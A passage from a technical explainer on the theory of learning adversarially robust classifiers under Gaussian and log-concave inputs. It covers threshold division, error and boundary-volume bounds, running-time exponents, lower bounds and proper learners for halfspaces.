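The last step turns the polynomial into a classifier by choosing a threshold. Averaged over random thresholds, both the standard error and the boundary volume are as small as the theorem requires, but possibly no single threshold achieves both. Suppose half of the thresholds give a standard error of 10% and a boundary volume of 8%, while the other half give 14% and 0%. The averages are 12% and 4%, but every threshold exceeds one of them.

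At least 80% of thresholds are within a factor of ten of both averages, but agnostic learning allows the error to increase by only ε, not tenfold.

Using different thresholds in different parts of the input space solves this. Each threshold has an error and a boundary volume, which together define a point in the plane. By a theorem of Carathéodory, a weighted average of at most three of these points equals the average over all thresholds. The algorithm finds three such thresholds and their weights.

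The algorithm then has to divide the space fairly among the three thresholds. If the second threshold has a weight of 30%, its part should contain 30% of the inputs it gets wrong and 30% of the inputs it leaves in danger. The same must hold for the other two, so there are six sets to divide in the right proportions. The algorithm uses a result from the mathematics of fair division, which also covers the problem of cutting up a necklace among thieves so that each gets a fair share of every kind of bead. 24 cuts perpendicular to the first coordinate axis are enough, and the algorithm uses samples to find suitable positions for them.

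Each cut may create a new decision boundary. A hyperplane adds at most 0.8r to the boundary volume, so 24 of them add at most about 19r. The algorithm needs few thresholds, and the number of cuts doesn't depend on d or ε. A simpler method would average over about 1/ε² random thresholds, but dividing the space among that many would add too much boundary.

### The guarantee

The finished classifier has standard error at most opt_K + ε, where opt_K is the lowest standard error of any classifier with boundary ratio at most K. The finished classifier's boundary volume at radius r is at most a constant times Kr. The user must choose K and r in advance, with K at least 1 and r at most 1/K. For larger r, Kr exceeds 1 and the bound on boundary volume would be trivial.

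Unlike the bound for the halfspace algorithm, this one has no separate ε term. If ε = 0.1 and r = 0.001, the halfspace bound on the boundary volume is of order 0.1, while this one is of order 0.001 for K = 1.

The constant in the new bound doesn't depend on d, but it is large. Lange and colleagues don't specify it, but adding up the terms in their proof gives at least 25r, mostly from the cuts, plus a multiple of Kr. At r = 0.01, the proof therefore can't guarantee a boundary volume below 25%, while a halfspace through the origin has a boundary volume of 0.8%. An actual run might need fewer cuts and produce a much smaller boundary volume.

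The theorem also limits the robust risk, which is at most the standard error plus the boundary volume. If we set ε = Kr, both terms in the exponent become 1/r². In time d^Õ(1/r²), the algorithm then returns a classifier with

robust risk ≤ opt_K + a constant times Kr.

Robust risk is never smaller than standard error, so no classifier in the class has a robust risk below opt_K. The learned classifier's robust risk is therefore within order Kr of the best in the class. Protecting against smaller perturbations takes longer here, because the allowed excess shrinks with r. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent is about 100 for r = 0.1 and about 10,000 for r = 0.01.

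### The size of the exponent

The table shows K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴ for several values, again without constants and logarithmic factors. The third column gives the exponent for L1 regression.

| K | ε | L1 regression | Robust, r = 0.01 | Robust, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 25 | 25 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 101 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 400 | 416 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |

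Robustness barely increases the exponent when Kr is well below ε, and doubles it when Kr equals ε. When Kr exceeds ε, the second term dominates. Since r is at most 1/K, the exponent is at most of order K²/ε⁴.

Even with the smaller values, the algorithm is far from practical. With an exponent of 100, the running time at d = 3,072 is about 10³⁴⁹ steps. The number of examples it needs is also a power of d, with an exponent of the same order. By contrast, a learner with unlimited computing time could learn a halfspace to within ε = 0.1 from about d/ε² examples, or roughly 300,000, ignoring constants.

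### What still depends on the dimension

For fixed K, ε and r, the radius, the guarantees on the standard error and the boundary volume, and the exponent of the running time do not depend on the dimension d. The running time still grows with d. If the exponent is 100, going from 3,072 coordinates to 150,528 multiplies the running time by about 10¹⁶⁹. The number of examples grows similarly.

For convex sets, K can also grow with d, and then the running time is not polynomial in d. At d = 3,072, the upper limit on K is 60. With K at that limit and ε = 0.1, the first term of the exponent alone is 360,000.

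Since r is at most 1, it is at most 1.8% of the typical input length at d = 3,072 and 0.26% at d = 150,528. A better algorithm couldn't change these percentages much, because every classifier that splits Gaussian inputs evenly has a boundary volume of at least 68% at r = 1.

The accuracy guarantee is only as good as the best classifier in the class. Suppose the true label is the sign of the product of 1,000 coordinates. A classifier with a small K can do little better than guessing, so opt_K is close to 50% and the robust classifier that the algorithm returns is nearly useless.

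### Lower bounds for any boundary ratio

Algorithms that use only statistical queries need an exponent of order K²/ε², even without a robustness requirement. Lange and colleagues derive this from a 2021 theorem by Diakonikolas, Kane, Pittas and Zarifis. The hard examples are classifiers that depend on a single hidden direction and switch labels up to k times along it. Each is a Boolean function of k parallel halfspaces, so its boundary ratio is at most 0.8k. Approximating the worst of these patterns to within order ε takes a polynomial of degree about k²/ε². The 2021 theorem turns this degree into a lower bound on the complexity of finding the hidden direction, as long as ε isn't too small compared with 1/d.

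When Kr is at most about ε, the robust learner's exponent is therefore nearly the best a statistical-query algorithm can achieve, and robustness adds at most constant and logarithmic factors to it. For larger radii, the lower bound is K²/ε² and the upper bound is K²/ε⁴, and nobody knows whether robustness makes learning harder there.

The table compares the two exponents for particular classes when Kr is at most about ε, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

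| Classifiers | Exponent for robust learning | Lower bound without robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Balls | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Boolean functions of m halfspaces | m²/ε² | m²/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | (log m)/ε² | (log m)/(log log m) + 1/ε² |
| Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | (log d)/ε² | log(1/ε) |
| Convex sets | √d/ε² | √d/(log d) + 1/ε² |

The bound for balls follows from the bound for halfspaces. A very large ball looks almost like a halfspace near the origin, so an algorithm that could learn all balls quickly could learn halfspaces just as quickly. The gap between the best known algorithm and the lower bound is widest for boxes, so a much faster method for them may exist.

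These bounds don't cover algorithms that use individual examples in other ways. For halfspaces, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) cites earlier work that also gives a lower bound on the running time under cryptographic assumptions.

### Learners that return a member of the class

A proper learner must return a classifier from the class it is learning, so a proper learner for halfspaces returns a halfspace. Because every halfspace has a boundary ratio of at most 0.8, the returned classifier is robust without noise limits, an extra coordinate or a correction.

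Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, gave the first such algorithm with a running time comparable to that of L1 regression. It uses a polynomial only to find out which directions matter:

1. Fit a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average squared error.
2. Calculate the polynomial's gradient at many inputs, and find the few directions in which the gradients are large on average.
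3. Discard the polynomial, and search through the halfspaces whose weight vectors lie within those directions.

The running time is d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶). The second term is the time the search takes, which doesn't depend on d because the number of directions doesn't.

Tikhonov and Vasilyan reduced this to d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5). They use the logistic loss, which penalises large errors less than the squared error does, so they need a polynomial of degree only 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴. They also penalise polynomials that vary in many directions, which keeps the final search small. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 the exponent of d falls from 10,000 to 100, and the search time falls from about 10^(1,000,000) to about 10³¹⁶, which is below the 10³⁴⁹ of the first term at d = 3,072.

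Their method also gave the first efficient proper learner for Boolean functions of m halfspaces. In its running time, the exponent of d is of order m² log(1/ε)/ε², and a further term depends on m and ε but not on d. Previously, the only known proper method for two or more halfspaces was exhaustive search, which takes time exponential in d.

Where a proper learner exists, its robustness guarantee is better. The boundary ratio of a Boolean function of m halfspaces is at most 0.8m, with no large unknown constant. This bound holds at every radius at once, whereas the algorithm of Lange and colleagues gives a guarantee for one chosen radius r, and its running time depends on r.

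The drawback is that a proper learner's error is compared only with that of the best classifier in its own class. Suppose an input's true label depends on whether it lies in the ball around the origin that contains half of all inputs. The ball has a boundary ratio of at most 2, so opt_K is zero for K = 2. A Boolean function of ten halfspaces depends on at most ten projections of the input, which reveal very little about its length. At d = 3,072, even the best such function misclassifies about 48% of inputs.

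### Other norms and distributions

The guarantees cover only ℓ2 perturbations, so for ℓ∞ attacks the guaranteed radius is again smaller by a factor of √d. The theorem of Lange and colleagues allows an ℓ2 radius of at most 1, so it covers ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.018 standard deviations per coordinate at d = 3,072, and 0.0026 at d = 150,528.

The theorem also requires standard Gaussian inputs. If Gaussian inputs vary more in some directions than in others, we can rescale them to make them standard, but this also stretches the perturbation ball. In a direction with a standard deviation of 0.05, rescaling turns a change of 0.1 into one of 2, which is more than the theorem allows.

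Lange and colleagues extend their result to strongly log-concave distributions with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, and strongly log-concave if that logarithm curves downwards at least as fast as the log-density of some Gaussian. The learner needs only labelled examples from the unknown distribution and a lower bound on this curvature. The guarantees and the exponent keep the same form, but constants in the exponent depend on the curvature.

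This extension depends on an approximation theorem that Bizeul and Klartag have announced and Bizeul presented in a September 2026 talk. The theorem would replace the facts about Hermite polynomials that the Gaussian proof uses. Lange and Vasilyan's halfspace algorithm doesn't need the theorem and already works for log-concave distributions whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, such as inputs spread evenly over a suitably scaled cube. For these distributions in general, no proper learner with a running time below exponential in d was known in 2025.

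Log-concave distributions have a single peak, so the extension does not cover inputs drawn from two Gaussian classes whose centres are far apart. It probably does not cover photographs either, because they vary much more in some directions than in others and may form separate clusters.

The general theorem is new. Lange and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed the method of adding a coordinate and the argument for dividing the space among thresholds. They also used other AI models to develop and check arguments, and they take full responsibility for the results. The argument about paths takes only a few lines to check, but the proofs that a suitable polynomial exists and that samples are enough to find it are much longer. The preprint is dated 23 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine these proofs.
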